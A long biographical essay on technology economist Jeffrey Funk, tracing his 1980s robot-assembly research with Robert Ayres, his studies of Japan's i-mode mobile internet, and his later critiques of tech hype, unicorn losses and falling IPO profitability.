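# Jeffrey Funk: the career of a technology economist and critic of technology hype

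## Education, early career and the robots that spread slowly

Jeffrey Lee Funk is a retired professor of technology management who taught in the United States, Japan and Singapore. He now writes, mostly for general readers, about new technologies that earn less and spread more slowly than their promoters predicted. According to Salon's author page *Jeffrey Lee Funk*, he has written more than 50 research articles and five books. In the columns on Mind Matters News' page *Jeffrey Funk*, he argues that today's startups do much worse than those of past decades and that the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) is a bubble. He was enthusiastic about factory robots in the 1980s and about internet services on mobile phones around 2000, but became critical with the startups of the 2010s. His current subject is generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or video).

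The term "technology economist" describes Funk's subject rather than his training. In a 2023 Mind Matters News podcast interview, *Jeffrey Funk on AI, Startups, and Big Tech*, he said that his dissertation, written in a faculty of engineering, was on the economics of robots. His later university posts were in business and management.

Several terms recur throughout Funk's work. Hype means claims about a technology's benefits or speed of arrival that go beyond the evidence. Funk uses "bubble" to mean that investors put more money into companies than the companies return, whereas economists more often use it to mean prices far above what future earnings justify. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time. Moore's law is the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which made computing cheaper for decades. Funk attributes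 most of the household improvements he accepts as real, especially phones and computers, to this trend. A unicorn is a privately held startup worth a billion dollars or more, and an IPO (initial public offering) is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange.

### Posts and dates

Funk was working in the semiconductor industry in 1978, as he mentioned in the 2023 interview, and received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 1984. By May 1987 he was at Westinghouse Electric's research and development center, the affiliation listed in Ayres and Funk (1987), *The Economic Benefits of Computer-Integrated Manufacturing (Paper I)*. He had moved to Kobe University in Japan by 1998, when its business review published Funk (1998), *The Competition between Regional Standards and the Success and Failure of Firms*. He was still there in February 2003, the date of a Kobe discussion paper,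 Funk (2003), *The Origins of New Industries*. He then became a professor of business at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. His speaker page for the COSM technology conference, *Jeffrey Lee Funk*, says he moved to the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2007. He was an associate professor of technology management there, and has since worked as a consultant and writer.

In 2023 an interviewer listed Pennsylvania State University among Funk's professorships but gave no years. He most likely held that post between Westinghouse and Kobe, though no dated record confirms this. Public biographies also don't give the dates when he joined Westinghouse, arrived in Kobe or left NUS. Two records conflict on when he left Hitotsubashi. A Japanese database of research grants, in NII's entry *JEFFREY Funk*, lists him as a professor at Hitotsubashi's innovation research center in 2009, on a project that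 ran from 2007 to 2009. He may have kept a link with the university after leaving for Singapore, or the database may show an out-of-date affiliation.

### Why assembly

Funk's doctoral adviser was Robert Ayres, who worked in Carnegie Mellon's Department of Engineering and Public Policy. Three years before Funk finished his doctorate, *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) surveyed where factories used robots and what might happen to displaced workers. Steve Miller then wrote a dissertation on robots that operate machines, and Funk wrote one on robots that assemble products. Ayres acknowledged a debt to both in *Future Trends in Factory Automation* (Ayres, 1987), a long review of manufacturing technology.

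That review explains why assembly seemed the most valuable task to automate. Maximum metal-cutting rates rose at least tenfold between 1925 and 1975, while assembly had hardly changed since Henry Ford's moving line, except that workers now held power tools. Factories that did automate relied on machinery built for a single product, which made each unit very cheaply but was close to worthless once the product changed. In the 1970s American carmakers could not convert their eight-cylinder engine plants to six-cylinder engines, because the drills, gear trains and transfer lines fitted only one design. A robot, at least in principle, needs only a new program to switch products.

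Funk's dissertation, *The Potential Societal Benefits from Developing Flexible Assembly Technologies*, covered benefits to society as well as profits to the firms that bought the machines. "Flexible" meant able to switch from one product to another. Ayres's review also reproduces a chart, credited to Funk and dated 1984, that estimates how far machine vision would improve between 1980 and 1990, measured by the number of picture elements a system can process per second divided by its cost. Vision mattered a great deal for assembly because a robot without it needs every part to arrive in exactly the expected position.

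Funk published part of his doctoral work in a journal as *The Potential Market for Robotic Assembly* (1986). He used published cost models of assembly systems, census data about manufacturers, and conversations with engineers at Westinghouse, Draper Laboratories and Unimation, the company behind the first widely known industrial robot. The National Science Foundation funded the research. Unlike a sales forecast, a potential market covers the work that robots could do at an acceptable cost, whether or not anyone buys them by a given year. Ayres made a crude estimate of the ceiling for American manufacturing by assuming one robot for every two semi-skilled machine operators, and got three to four million robots. He thought this much too high if the machines ran around the clock. About 24,000 robots were actually at work in 1986.

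### Rules for robots

According to Ayres, the United States had about 200 robots in 1970 and 1,100 in 1974, and a 1975 market report predicted 24,000 by 1977. The actual figure for 1977 was less than 18% of that, and the country took roughly nine more years to reach 24,000. Forecasters in the 1980s still expected between 50,000 and 150,000 by 1990.

Much of the delay came from the cost of putting a robot to work. American makers produced 3,060 robots in 1983, worth $330 million, or about $108,000 each. Engineering a new application could cost up to twice the price of the robot, so a factory might spend another $200,000 before the robot could start work. Programming languages were clumsy and differed from maker to maker. Robot makers also kept their operating systems secret, which made it hard to connect a robot to the machines around it.

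Expert systems offered a way to reduce the largest of these costs. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules and applies them to the facts of a case. The standard example was MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford that reasoned about bacterial infections. The US Office of Technology Assessment included one of its rules in *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a 1984 primer for a report on factories. If a program could use such rules to work out how to grip a part and in what order to fit it, an engineer would no longer have to specify every movement for every new product.

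In the 2023 interview, Funk recalled that people expected expert systems to play a major part in cutting the cost of programming robots. He said the systems disappointed because their rules multiplied and they became complicated very quickly. Factories make this problem worse because parts arrive tilted, worn or slightly the wrong size, and each exception needs another rule.

### The 1987 paper

Ayres and Funk wrote their joint paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, where Ayres led a project on computer-integrated manufacturing. This is the use of computers to control the making of discrete goods, from design and cutting to assembly, inspection and shipping. According to the paper's introduction, the main reason to automate was human error rather than high wages. Factories depended on people for thousands of small yes-or-no decisions a day, and the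 organization that guarded against their mistakes made factories rigid.

Ayres and Funk then sorted the economic benefits into five kinds:

- Labor saving: a robot does the work of a semi-skilled operator.
- Added capacity: better scheduling and unattended night shifts get more output from machines the firm already owns.
- Capital sharing: the same equipment serves several products, or successive generations of one product, so the firm does not scrap it at each change.
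- Product quality: sensors reduce defects and permit fuller inspection.
- Faster improvement of the product: redesign becomes cheaper, so firms redesign more often.

They thought only the first three would quickly raise a firm's profits. Better quality and performance raise profits more slowly, and in the long run nearly all the gains go to customers and workers because of competition. This affects diffusion because a firm buys a machine for the profit it can keep, however much everyone else benefits.

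They estimated that profit using the experience curve, a rule of thumb that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The formula is C = C₁ × N^(−b), where C is the cost of a unit, C₁ the cost of the first, N the total number made so far, and b a constant that differs between industries. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls to 80% of the original after one doubling, 64% after two, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, after ten. A machine that cost $100,000 at the start would then cost about $11,000. But ten doublings require a 1,024-fold increase in cumulative output, which takes longer for a product that sells by the hundred than for one that sells by the million.

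The percentage matters as much as the number of doublings. Ayres and Funk wrote that each doubling typically cuts cost to between 90% and 60% of its previous level. After ten doublings, cost falls to 35% of the original at the slow end of that range and 0.6% at the fast end.

Ayres and Funk next asked when a firm's profits would keep growing. Their model gives each firm a monopoly in its own niche, an assumption they admitted looked "very heroic", and lets output grow at a steady rate. To sell the extra output, the firm has to lower its price by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. Profits keep growing only if experience lowers costs faster than the firm lowers its price, which requires an elasticity greater than 1/b. An industry with b at 0.5 needs an elasticity above 2, which is possible in a fast-growing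 business such as semiconductors. With b at 0.1, the elasticity has to exceed 10, and no mature industry comes near that. They concluded that a few large firms sharing a slow-growing market have little reason to innovate. Many of the factories that might have bought robots belonged to such firms.

The section on diffusion goes back to a working paper that Funk and Ayres drafted in January 1983, while Funk was still a student. Adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as the market fills. Forecasters fitted such curves to past sales, and the fit was usually good. But they estimated the curve's constants from those sales, so they could not use it to predict how fast a brand-new technology would spread.

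Funk and Ayres instead started with an individual firm that sets its prices over a number of years to maximize total profit, counting later profits for less, and can bear only so much loss along the way. A low opening price wins customers, and the extra production brings costs down sooner, but the firm sells below cost for a while. The faster it wants to expand, the more it loses at the beginning, so the loss it can bear determines how fast the technology spreads. In their calculations over 25 years, a higher starting cost reduced both the final market share and the total profit, and above a certain starting cost the firm did best to produce nothing. A firm with a sound plan could also go bankrupt if its cash ran out before the profits came. Funk returned to cumulative losses three decades later, when he began to examine startups.

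The model had a weakness as a forecasting tool because it relied on the starting cost, the slope of the experience curve and the response of demand, which were all guesses for assembly robots in 1987. The paper gives no year by which robots would be common.

### What he remembers and what he wrote

Funk describes this period more harshly than his publications would suggest. In 2023 he told Mind Matters News that he had been "part of that hype" and had believed robots would take over the world. He said he had expected many of the things that excite people now to arrive by 1990, because his professors told him they would. Robots instead spread "somewhat slowly over the past 40 years", and AI was slow as well.

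Funk was recalling this about four decades later, and he now argues against technology forecasts partly by pointing to old ones that failed. The 1987 paper is more guarded. Its introduction describes an unmanned factory as foreseeable and says that microprocessors linked to sensors will "soon" coordinate production better than existing methods, but that introduction was taken from the prospectus for Ayres's project. The analysis that follows is mostly about what holds adoption back.

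Ayres is the professor whose views are easiest to check. In two 1987 papers, he thought it "quite safe" to project that robots guided by vision or touch would be practical by 1990, the date Funk remembers, and fairly widespread by 2000. He also wrote that robots would not replace all machine operators for at least three or four decades, and that market forecasts for automation had been consistently too optimistic. Neither of these last two statements suggests that he expected a takeover by 1990. But the papers came three years after Funk's doctorate, and optimism may have faded by then. Professors also say things in seminars that they would not put in print. Funk's memory is probably a fair guide to what a graduate student in robotics believed in 1984, but it is weak evidence that he or Ayres ever published such a forecast.

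His next large project, the 477-page book *The Teamwork Advantage: An Inside Look at Japanese Product and Technology Development* (Productivity Press, 1992), was more about people than machines. It was connected to his 1987 paper, which included the hypothesis that large manufacturers would turn to computer-integrated production only after they had taken the easier savings from statistical quality control, better materials planning and just-in-time delivery, in which parts reach the line as workers need them. Just-in-time was a Japanese method, and it depended far more on how a company organized its work than on what equipment it bought. Japan was also ahead in equipment. Ayres cited a 1985 count of 100 flexible manufacturing systems there and 46 in the United States. Within a few years of the book's publication, Funk was teaching in Kobe, and he was living in Japan when its telephone companies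 began selling internet access on phones.

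## Mobile internet research in Japan

On 22 February 1999 the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo launched i-mode, the first mobile internet service to succeed commercially. Subscribers could exchange e-mail, read short text pages, check a bank balance and buy extras such as horoscopes for 100 to 300 yen (roughly $1 to $3) a month. Funk was already studying the company. *Standards, Information, and Complementary Assets* (Funk, 1999), dated the day after the launch, examined how DoCoMo and its suppliers had come to dominate Japan's digital phone market. He spent the next seven years urging Western companies to learn from i-mode.

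He did this work at Kobe and, from 2003, at Hitotsubashi University. According to a CV in an annual report of Hitotsubashi's Institute of Innovation Research, he joined Westinghouse in 1985, Pennsylvania State University in 1991 and Kobe in 1996.

### How i-mode grew

Funk's *Business Models and Contents/Applications in the Mobile Internet Market* reports that Japan had more than 17 million mobile internet subscribers at the end of August 2000, 10.8 million of them with DoCoMo. Its summary gives only the month, but the year can be inferred from another of his Kobe papers, *The Mobile Internet Market*, which reports 10.4 million i-mode users in mid-August and dates its table of services 1 August 2000. The national total had been 2.2 million at the end of October 1999, so it had grown by more than 20% a month on average, though growth had slowed to about 10% a month by the end of the summer.

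A typical i-mode user paid a fixed 300 yen a month, another 1,500 to 2,000 yen for data, and about 300 yen for content. DoCoMo collected the content fees through the phone bill, passed 91% of them to the content providers, and kept about 27 yen per user, far less than the data charges. It could afford to keep so little because people used data whenever they downloaded a cartoon or a horoscope. The service added about 25% to the 8,000 yen a month that a subscriber already spent on calls.

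In 2000 Funk explained demand for the mobile internet with a distinction from *Blown to Bits*, a business book by Philip Evans and Thomas Wurster. "Richness" is the depth and quality of information, and "reach" is the number of people who share it. A phone had a tiny screen but was always in someone's pocket, so it offered little richness but a lot of reach. Young people, who were often away from a desk, cared more about reach. More than 35% of i-mode users were under 25, and entertainment accounted for 55% of visits to the sites on DoCoMo's official menu. Funk advised American and European firms to start with young people and simple entertainment rather than squeeze the existing web onto a small screen.

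### Content, handsets and billing

*Solving the Startup Problem in Western Mobile Internet Markets*, Funk's paper from about 2006, gives a fuller explanation. It begins with network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it or more complementary products appear. A telephone is useless if only one person has one, and a phone that displays web pages is not much better if nobody makes pages for it. The first users get little from such a product, so few people want to be first, and other firms see no reason to make anything for so small an audience. This is called a network start-up problem, and it is unrelated to startup companies. AT&T's picture phone failed for this reason in the 1970s.

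DoCoMo's i-mode service needed content, handsets and billing at the same time. Firms would not write entertainment for phones until they had a way to collect very small payments, and a billing system earned nothing without content to sell. Content also had to look the same on every handset, so DoCoMo chose a compact version of HTML, the language used for web pages, and had manufacturers build phones that displayed it consistently. It also charged by the packet, a small unit of data, rather than by the minute. Funk thought packet charging was essential because rival Japanese services grew very slowly until they adopted it.

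i-mode started with 67 official content providers, many of them banks. Entertainment firms made up 9% of providers in February 1999 and more than half by September, by which time the total had tripled. Ringtones show how one part of the system pulled the others along. In June 1999 a company called Giga Networks began to sell musical scores through i-mode. The phones could play the tunes but could not download them directly, so customers copied each score onto paper and typed it back in on the keypad. More than 150,000 people, over a tenth of all i-mode subscribers, had signed up by the end of September. Manufacturers noticed, and the next generation of handsets downloaded the tones directly. Ringtones eventually brought in 40 to 60% of the paid mobile internet sales of Japan's three main operators, according to *Mobile Innovation and the Music Business in Japan*.

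Funk argued that Japan then solved the start-up problem a second time, for more practical services. DoCoMo's e-mail appeared on the phone automatically, cost almost nothing to receive and could include a link to any website. A shop could therefore e-mail its customers a coupon without being listed on the official menu. By September 2000, more than half of the traffic went to sites outside that menu, up from a quarter at the end of 1999. Funk valued this stage most because it brought phones into retailing, deliveries and repair work.

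Funk's figures support the contrast with Europe but make the Japanese market look less varied than he described. Japanese users bought $3.4 billion of services by phone in 2003, compared with less than $100 million in Western Europe. About three-quarters of the Japanese total was listed as "gambling and other services".

### Why Western operators were slow

The first of Funk's two main reasons was standard setting, meaning who decides how phones and networks work together. In Japan the operators told manufacturers what to build. In *Mobile Phone Industry*, Funk described how DoCoMo gave four manufacturers early details of its digital standard, and in return they withheld new handsets from its rivals for six months. DoCoMo's share of new subscribers rose from 48% in August 1996 to over 60% in October, when it had the first phone under 100 grams and its rivals were cutting their phone subsidies.

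European operators had much less control. Most used GSM, a digital standard that let customers move a small card from one phone to another and use any phone on any GSM network. Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson founded the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP) Forum in 1997 to set common rules for the mobile internet. It had more than 500 members by mid-2001, but manufacturers could not agree on how a phone should display a page. The forum also set no standards for small payments, ringtones or screen savers.

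Funk's second reason was what he called "mental models", beliefs that managers form from past experience and keep after conditions change. Western operators designed banking and travel services for business customers because they had many of them and profited from their calls abroad. No Western operator introduced a system for small payments until the second half of 2002. Many Western observers attributed i-mode's success to Japanese culture, long train journeys and a shortage of home computers, and concluded that they had nothing to copy.

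Funk had good evidence against the view that i-mode succeeded because of conditions peculiar to Japan. In 1999 about 21% of people in Japan used the internet on a computer, compared with 19% in Europe as a whole. Text messaging took off first in Scandinavia, where computer use was highest, and i-mode also did well in rural parts of Japan where people drove to work. Korean operators, who controlled their handsets and did not think of Japan as exotic, copied most of the system within about a year. SK Telecom's data revenue rose from less than $4 per subscriber in 2000 to more than $40 in 2004.

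But Funk had himself used trains as an explanation, writing in 2000 that news sold well on i-mode partly because commuters had no room to open a newspaper. The mental models of Western managers are also harder to establish than the disagreements over standards. Between 2000 and 2004 Funk interviewed more than 100 participants in Japan's mobile internet and just over 25 elsewhere, so he knew much less about how Western managers thought. Those managers may simply have been protecting their profits. A text message in Europe cost about 15 times as much as receiving an e-mail on a Japanese phone, and its profit margin was above 80%. Funk conceded that operators who doubted that cheap mail would be profitable "may be right", since DoCoMo had long been less profitable than they were.

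In *Japan's mobile internet success story*, Lindmark, Bohlin and Andersson (2004) concluded that Europe needed a balance of coordination within the industry, experiments with services and strong competition. Funk agreed on the need for coordination, which DoCoMo achieved by controlling its handsets. He gave competition a smaller part in Japan's success, although in his own account the second-largest operator, KDDI, added packet charging and small payments only after i-mode's success forced it to.

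In *DoCoMo*, a review of several books on the company, Steinbock (2003) put more weight on market power. DoCoMo had nearly 60% of Japanese subscribers, so it could bargain hard with other companies in the industry. This fits what Funk wrote about handsets, but it is much less encouraging for European operators, because gaining such a large market share is harder than changing their beliefs about teenagers. Gerald Faulhaber, a professor at Wharton, told the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that i-mode also benefited from attractive phones and low internet use in Japan. Low internet use is a reasonable explanation for the difference from the United States, where 42% of people were online by computer in 1999, but it does not explain why Europe lagged.

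### Three books and their sponsors

Funk turned this research into three books. *Global Competition Between and Within Standards: The Case of Mobile Phones* (Palgrave, 2002) examines why some phone standards spread around the world. It attributes their spread to both committees, which agree on standards, and markets, which determine whether anyone uses them. Steinbock reported that Funk used this model to explain the spread of GSM and the rise of Nokia and Ericsson. By contrast, Japan opened its first mobile phone network in 1979, two years ahead of other countries, but no other country adopted the closed standard behind it.

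*The Mobile Internet: How Japan Dialed Up and the West Disconnected* (ISI Publications, 2001) is dated earlier, but Steinbock called it the sequel. Funk argued that Japanese operators began with simple services for young users and let both the services and the users become more sophisticated. He then had to explain why the West lost despite having the more open standard. In a Tokyo lecture, *The Greater Success of the Japanese Mobile Internet*, Funk (2002) answered that the mobile internet was a "disruptive technology", one that is worse than existing products in some respects and better in others. Such a product suits new customers first. Network effects then widened Japan's lead, which Funk attributed to favorable conditions, good decisions and chance.

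The third book, *Mobile Disruption* (Funk, 2004), applied the same idea to future uses of phones. Its chapters cover entertainment, marketing, shopping, navigation, tickets and money, and links to company computer systems. Funk expected faster processors, more memory and better screens to make each of these practical in turn. DoCoMo released its first phones with a built-in payment chip in mid-2004, a few months after the book came out.

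By then Funk had consulted for DoCoMo, its rival J-Phone, Nokia, Hutchison Telecom, KPN and Bouygues Telecom. In 2004 he received the NTT DoCoMo Mobile Science Award for his research on the industry. These ties gave him access to managers and data, and a reason to think well of DoCoMo. He still criticized the company in 2000, complaining that its strict control of its official menu shut out new firms and doubting that it would pick winners any better than Japan's trade ministry had.

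Funk was more optimistic about DoCoMo itself. In *Technology, Competition, and Alliances in the Japanese Mobile Internet/Intranet Market*, he wrote that its early start in software, navigation and faster networks would "probably guarantee its domination of the market for many years to come". DoCoMo still had nearly 60% of the Japanese market in 2003, but KDDI had begun to take new subscribers from it in 2002 with faster services, an area where Funk had expected DoCoMo's lead to last.

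### Apps before the iPhone

In *Key technological trajectories and the expansion of mobile Internet applications*, Funk (2004) wrote that the phone was becoming an entertainment player, a shopping device, a navigation tool, and a new kind of ticket and money. He included programs written in Java, a language that let phones run downloaded software, among the improvements behind this change. People now use apps for all of these purposes, which Funk described three years before Apple launched the iPhone.

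He had less to say about how people would get the software. His main recommendation to Western operators was cheap mail with links to web pages, and Java was one technical improvement among many. The table of contents of *Mobile Disruption* lists games, maps and discount coupons, but has no heading for a store where independent programmers sell their work. Phone apps were already on sale. According to *App Development Before the iPhone* (2017), by the software studio Larva Labs, people outside North America were installing them on small Nokia phones, usually by text message from a scattering of independent stores. Recommending apps in 2004 was sensible advice about a small existing market. Apple's store opened in July 2008, and iPhone users downloaded 100 million apps in its first two months, according to Internet News' *Happy Together*.

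Funk was right on the larger question, that phones would become a main route to the internet. Some well-known commentators had dismissed i-mode as a local curiosity. His practical advice also proved sound. In late 2002 the largest Western operators began to offer entertainment, small payments and phones built to their own specifications. One of their services, Vodafone Live!, had more than 15 million subscribers outside Japan by the end of 2004, and entertainment dominated the traffic.

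DoCoMo gained little from this abroad. More than ten small operators licensed i-mode, but manufacturers had little interest in building phones for them, and at the end of 2004 the operators had only four models to sell. *The mobile internet was born 16 years ago in Japan*, on the website of the consultancy Eurotechnology, calls the result "Galapagos syndrome", after the islands where species evolved in isolation.

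Funk expected a common design to replace phones made for each operator, and he knew from the history of computers that established firms often leave such changes to newcomers. But he thought new operators, wireless technologies such as WiFi, or governments might open up the Western market. He suggested that governments could require cheap mail and fairer terms for content firms. Instead, two newcomers, the computer maker Apple and the search company Google, took over the decisions about what a phone could do. Funk had expected operators to keep those decisions until a common design emerged.

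## The Singapore course and the turn to writing about startup losses

Funk had been optimistic about phones because their components were steadily improving. In Singapore he turned this reasoning into a general test for new technologies. By the end of the 2010s he thought most of the technologies that excited investors failed this test.

He had begun to look beyond phones before he left Tokyo. *Technology Trajectories and the Birth of New Industries*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes his study of 19 electronics industries, including digital watches and personal computers. At NUS he taught a course on the economics of new technologies for seven years, according to the author's note to *The Downside of Tech Hype*, an article on Scientific American's blog network. His COSM profile says that the course made him an early critic of startups and venture capitalists, and that in it he identified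 the difficulties of ride sharing, driverless vehicles and AI. The profile sometimes uses the first person, so it is best read as Funk's own account, and it does not say when he reached these conclusions.

### Cost, performance and what users need

Funk's method starts with a measure of cost or performance that matters to users. He follows it over several years, compares it with the level users need, and asks what is driving any improvement. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, a 2019 essay in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he added two checks, on how existing installations are doing and on what happened to similar technologies in the past.

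Augmented reality headsets, which lay computer images over the wearer's view, are a good example. Users want a small headset with a wide field of view. In *Why Are Start-Ups Losing So Much Money?*, a winter 2024 article in the journal American Affairs, Funk wrote that even Apple's Vision Pro was no smaller than earlier headsets, because a smaller headset has a narrower field of view. Nausea was as much of a problem as it had been 20 years before. Microsoft's contract with the US Army implied a price of $183,000 per headset, yet the headsets still made soldiers feel sick. Funk concluded that suppliers should look for niche customers with a strong need or modest requirements instead of waiting for a mass market.

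He applied the same method to ride sharing by comparing it with online shopping. Faster and cheaper internet connections let Amazon show pictures and video, which helped it expand from books into clothing. Uber and Lyft use the same cars, drivers and roads as taxis, and have automated only the dispatcher. Cheaper phones bring them more customers but do not let a driver carry more people per hour. Funk therefore expected that they could profit only by raising fares or cutting pay. When Uber later made a profit, he attributed it to fares, which rose 50% per trip in the United States between late 2019 and the end of 2023. In his comparison, Funk gives little weight to the time drivers spend without a passenger, which better matching can reduce even with the same cars and roads.

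The result also depends on which measure he chooses. In a January 2024 column for Mind Matters, Funk acknowledged that the best measure was debatable, but he found little sign of improvement in delivery drones, air taxis or hyperloop (a proposed train in a near-vacuum tube). He judged drones partly by whether they could deliver to high-rise apartments. Drones could fail that test for years while getting much better at carrying medicine to remote clinics.

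### Where improvement comes from

In *Technology Change and the Rise of New Industries*, Funk (2013) tried to explain why industries form when they do. According to the publisher's description, technologies whose cost and performance improve exponentially (by a roughly constant percentage each year) are more likely to become new industries. Improvements in one technology can also make new systems possible, as better chips did for computers.

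An early chapter of the book covers geometrical scaling, the gains that come from making something larger or smaller. A pipe with twice the diameter and the same wall thickness needs about twice the material but has four times the area for liquid to flow through. Chips benefit from smaller transistors, because halving a transistor's length and width fits four times as many into the same space.

This differs from the experience curve, which Funk had used with Ayres in the 1980s and which ties cost to the number of units a firm has made. The difference is clearest in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015), which examined 13 science-based technologies that improved before anyone produced them commercially. On a strict reading of the experience curve, a product with no output has no reason to get cheaper. In a later article for Issues in Science and Technology,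 *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, Funk explained that advances in science help engineers find better designs for products and production processes.

The departure is only partial. The 13 cases show that technologies can improve without commercial production, but not how much production contributes once sales begin. In 2019 Funk still accepted that scale can lower costs, by amounts that differ between industries, but he rejected the assumption that growth would do so automatically. In his early model with Ayres, a firm sold below cost at first because higher output would make its product cheaper. A ride-sharing company could also sell below cost for years without its costs ever falling.

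### The 2019 essay and its critics

*What's Behind Technological Hype?* begins with startup losses. Ride-sharing companies around the world lost more than $7 billion in 2018, and Uber, Lyft and the office-rental company WeWork had lost more than any startups before them. Startups were also staying private twice as long as they had during the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, so they had more time to become profitable before going public.

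Funk then argued that innovation had slowed. He cited the economist Robert Gordon's history of falling American productivity growth, and a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found that new drugs, better crop yields and faster chips each required many more researchers than 50 years earlier. He also gave the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. In 2001 the National Science Foundation forecast that its market would reach $1 trillion by 2015. That forecast covered the whole field, but the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most heavily promoted kinds, was still far below $5 billion in 2019.

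Funk blamed the gap between promises and results on people who profit from optimism. Consultants, whose number had grown fivefold since 1970, sell advice to companies that fear falling behind. University press offices imply that products are close when researchers know they are decades away. American entrepreneurship programs increased from about 16 in 1970 to more than 2,000 in 2014. Online media sustain the excitement because websites devoted to a single technology need page views and companies pay for articles that look like news.

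Funk also criticized Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who popularized disruptive innovation, the theory that cheap, inferior products improve until they displace established ones. Funk had used the theory to explain i-mode. He kept it in his 2013 book but made exponential improvement a condition. By 2019 he thought such improvement rarely happened and called the theory discredited.

Funk proposed better economic analysis as the remedy. He wanted academics and journalists to check old forecasts, including their own, and universities to count profitable startups and new products instead of venture capital raised. He also wanted engineering students to learn about costs and business students to learn about technology. He thought a more careful industry might have used ride-sharing data to plan bus routes and choose vehicles of different sizes.

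The magazine published three replies in *Combatting Tech Hype* (winter 2020). Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland, who wrote *Bubbles and Crashes*, doubted that better calculation would help much. They argued that nobody can know the value of a really new technology in advance, so investors rely on stories about the future. These stories can produce bubbles, but they can also attract the money and people a risky project needs. Goldfarb and Kirsch defended ruinous failures as a sign that people in an economy still take big risks. They would rather increase the number of people who can afford to fail than reduce the number of failures.

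Martin Kenney of the University of California, Davis, agreed that scientists and companies exaggerate, but thought digital platforms were transforming the economy and that innovators sometimes need blind faith. The economist Carlota Perez blamed inequality and a financial system that rewards speculation. She thought Funk's reforms were useful but not enough without changes to taxes and government policy.

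The magazine printed no answer from Funk with the replies. He disagrees with Goldfarb and Kirsch less than it appears. They suggested asking how much of a promised future depends on parts that are still imaginary, which is close to his own questions about existing installations and rates of improvement. Uncertainty is a better defense for nuclear fusion than for ride sharing, whose cars, drivers and roads already existed. Their case for useful failure is harder to dismiss, since Funk counts the losses of failed startups but not what other companies learn from them.

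### Unicorns and the "unproductive bubble"

Funk examined the losses more fully in *The Crisis of Venture Capital* (2021), also published in American Affairs. He collected accounts for 73 current and former American unicorns founded after 2003. Only six were profitable in 2019, although 45 were more than ten years old. In 2020, seven of 70 were profitable. Older unicorns lost at least as much per dollar of revenue as younger ones, so he saw little reason to expect the companies to become profitable as they aged. He also cited Morgan Stanley's report that venture capital had barely outperformed the stock market since the late 1990s, despite its higher risk.

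Funk contrasted the unicorns with 24 older startups, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and found that 22 of the older group were profitable by their tenth year. The comparison is unfair to the unicorns. He chose the older companies because they eventually joined the 100 most valuable in the United States, and companies that successful will naturally show earlier profits. The unicorns only had to persuade private investors that they were worth a billion dollars. Even among the older companies, Nvidia took 24 years to become so valuable and Apple took 28, according to the version of his table that Mind Matters (2025) published.

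Funk attributed startup losses mainly to a shortage of new technologies to exploit. Startups had moved into low-tech, heavily regulated businesses such as taxis and lending, and used investors' money to undercut their competitors. He accused business schools of teaching students how to collect revenue while neglecting the technology that creates value. That criticism fits poorly with his work on i-mode, where billing and payments to content firms had mattered as much as the phones. He traced the shortage of new technologies to the move of basic research from corporate laboratories to universities, where scientists spend their time on grants and papers.

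In 2022 Funk began to compare the technology boom with earlier bubbles. *Blinded by the Hype*, which he wrote with Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called the boom an "unproductive bubble". They argued that people buy what they find useful, so sales show how much they value a technology. By 2000, e-commerce had annual revenue of $446 billion in 2020 dollars. Vinsel and Funk put revenue at $16 billion for virtual reality and $1.9 billion for blockchain, a shared transaction record that many computers store and update.

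Funk, Vinsel and McConnell extended the comparison later that year in *Web3, the Metaverse, and the Lack of Useful Innovation*. The dot-com crash left behind online shopping and business software, but they expected the current bubble to leave hardly anything, much like the housing bubble that burst in 2008. The comparison is the nearest Funk came to answering the argument that failure can be useful, because it implies that the benefit depends on what investors' money built. One of their cases was the Australian stock exchange's plan to replace its settlement system with a blockchain. The project had gone at least five times over budget and was on hold after five delays.

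However, market size is a rough measure. The two 2022 articles put virtual reality at $16 billion and $6 billion, and big data at $46 billion and $163 billion. The larger big data figure includes analytics and AI, so the difference comes largely from definitions. Low sales could also mean either that a technology is useless or that it is still young.

### Profitability at the IPO

Funk most often measures startup health by the share of companies that are profitable when they go public and by the size of their cumulative losses. The first measure comes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Funk wrote in 2024 that only 22% of startups were profitable in 2021, compared with 80% in the early 1980s. But Ritter's figures cover only technology companies that went public in a given year, not startups in general, and they exclude biotechnology. From 1980 to 1984, the yearly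 share that was profitable ranged from 70% to 91%, so 80% is a fair summary.

These figures come from the January 2026 edition of Ritter (2026), *Initial Public Offerings*:

| Year | Technology listings | Profitable | Median annual sales (2024 dollars) | Median age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 22 | 91% | $64 million | 6.5 |
| 1983 | 173 | 70% | $27 million | 6 |
| 1990 | 32 | 94% | $69 million | 8.5 |
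| 2000 | 261 | 14% | $23 million | 5 |
| 2010 | 33 | 64% | $170 million | 11 |
| 2014 | 53 | 17% | $119 million | 11 |
| 2021 | 126 | 22% | $234 million | 12 |
| 2025 | 34 | 24% | $90 million | 12 |

The decline was uneven. Most of the technology companies that listed in 2010 were profitable, and the profitable share was lower in 2014 than in 2021. Inflation hardly affects the share, which depends only on whether each company made a profit in the year before its listing. Neither small size nor youth can explain the losses, since the companies that listed in 2021 were older and had much higher sales than those of the early 1980s.

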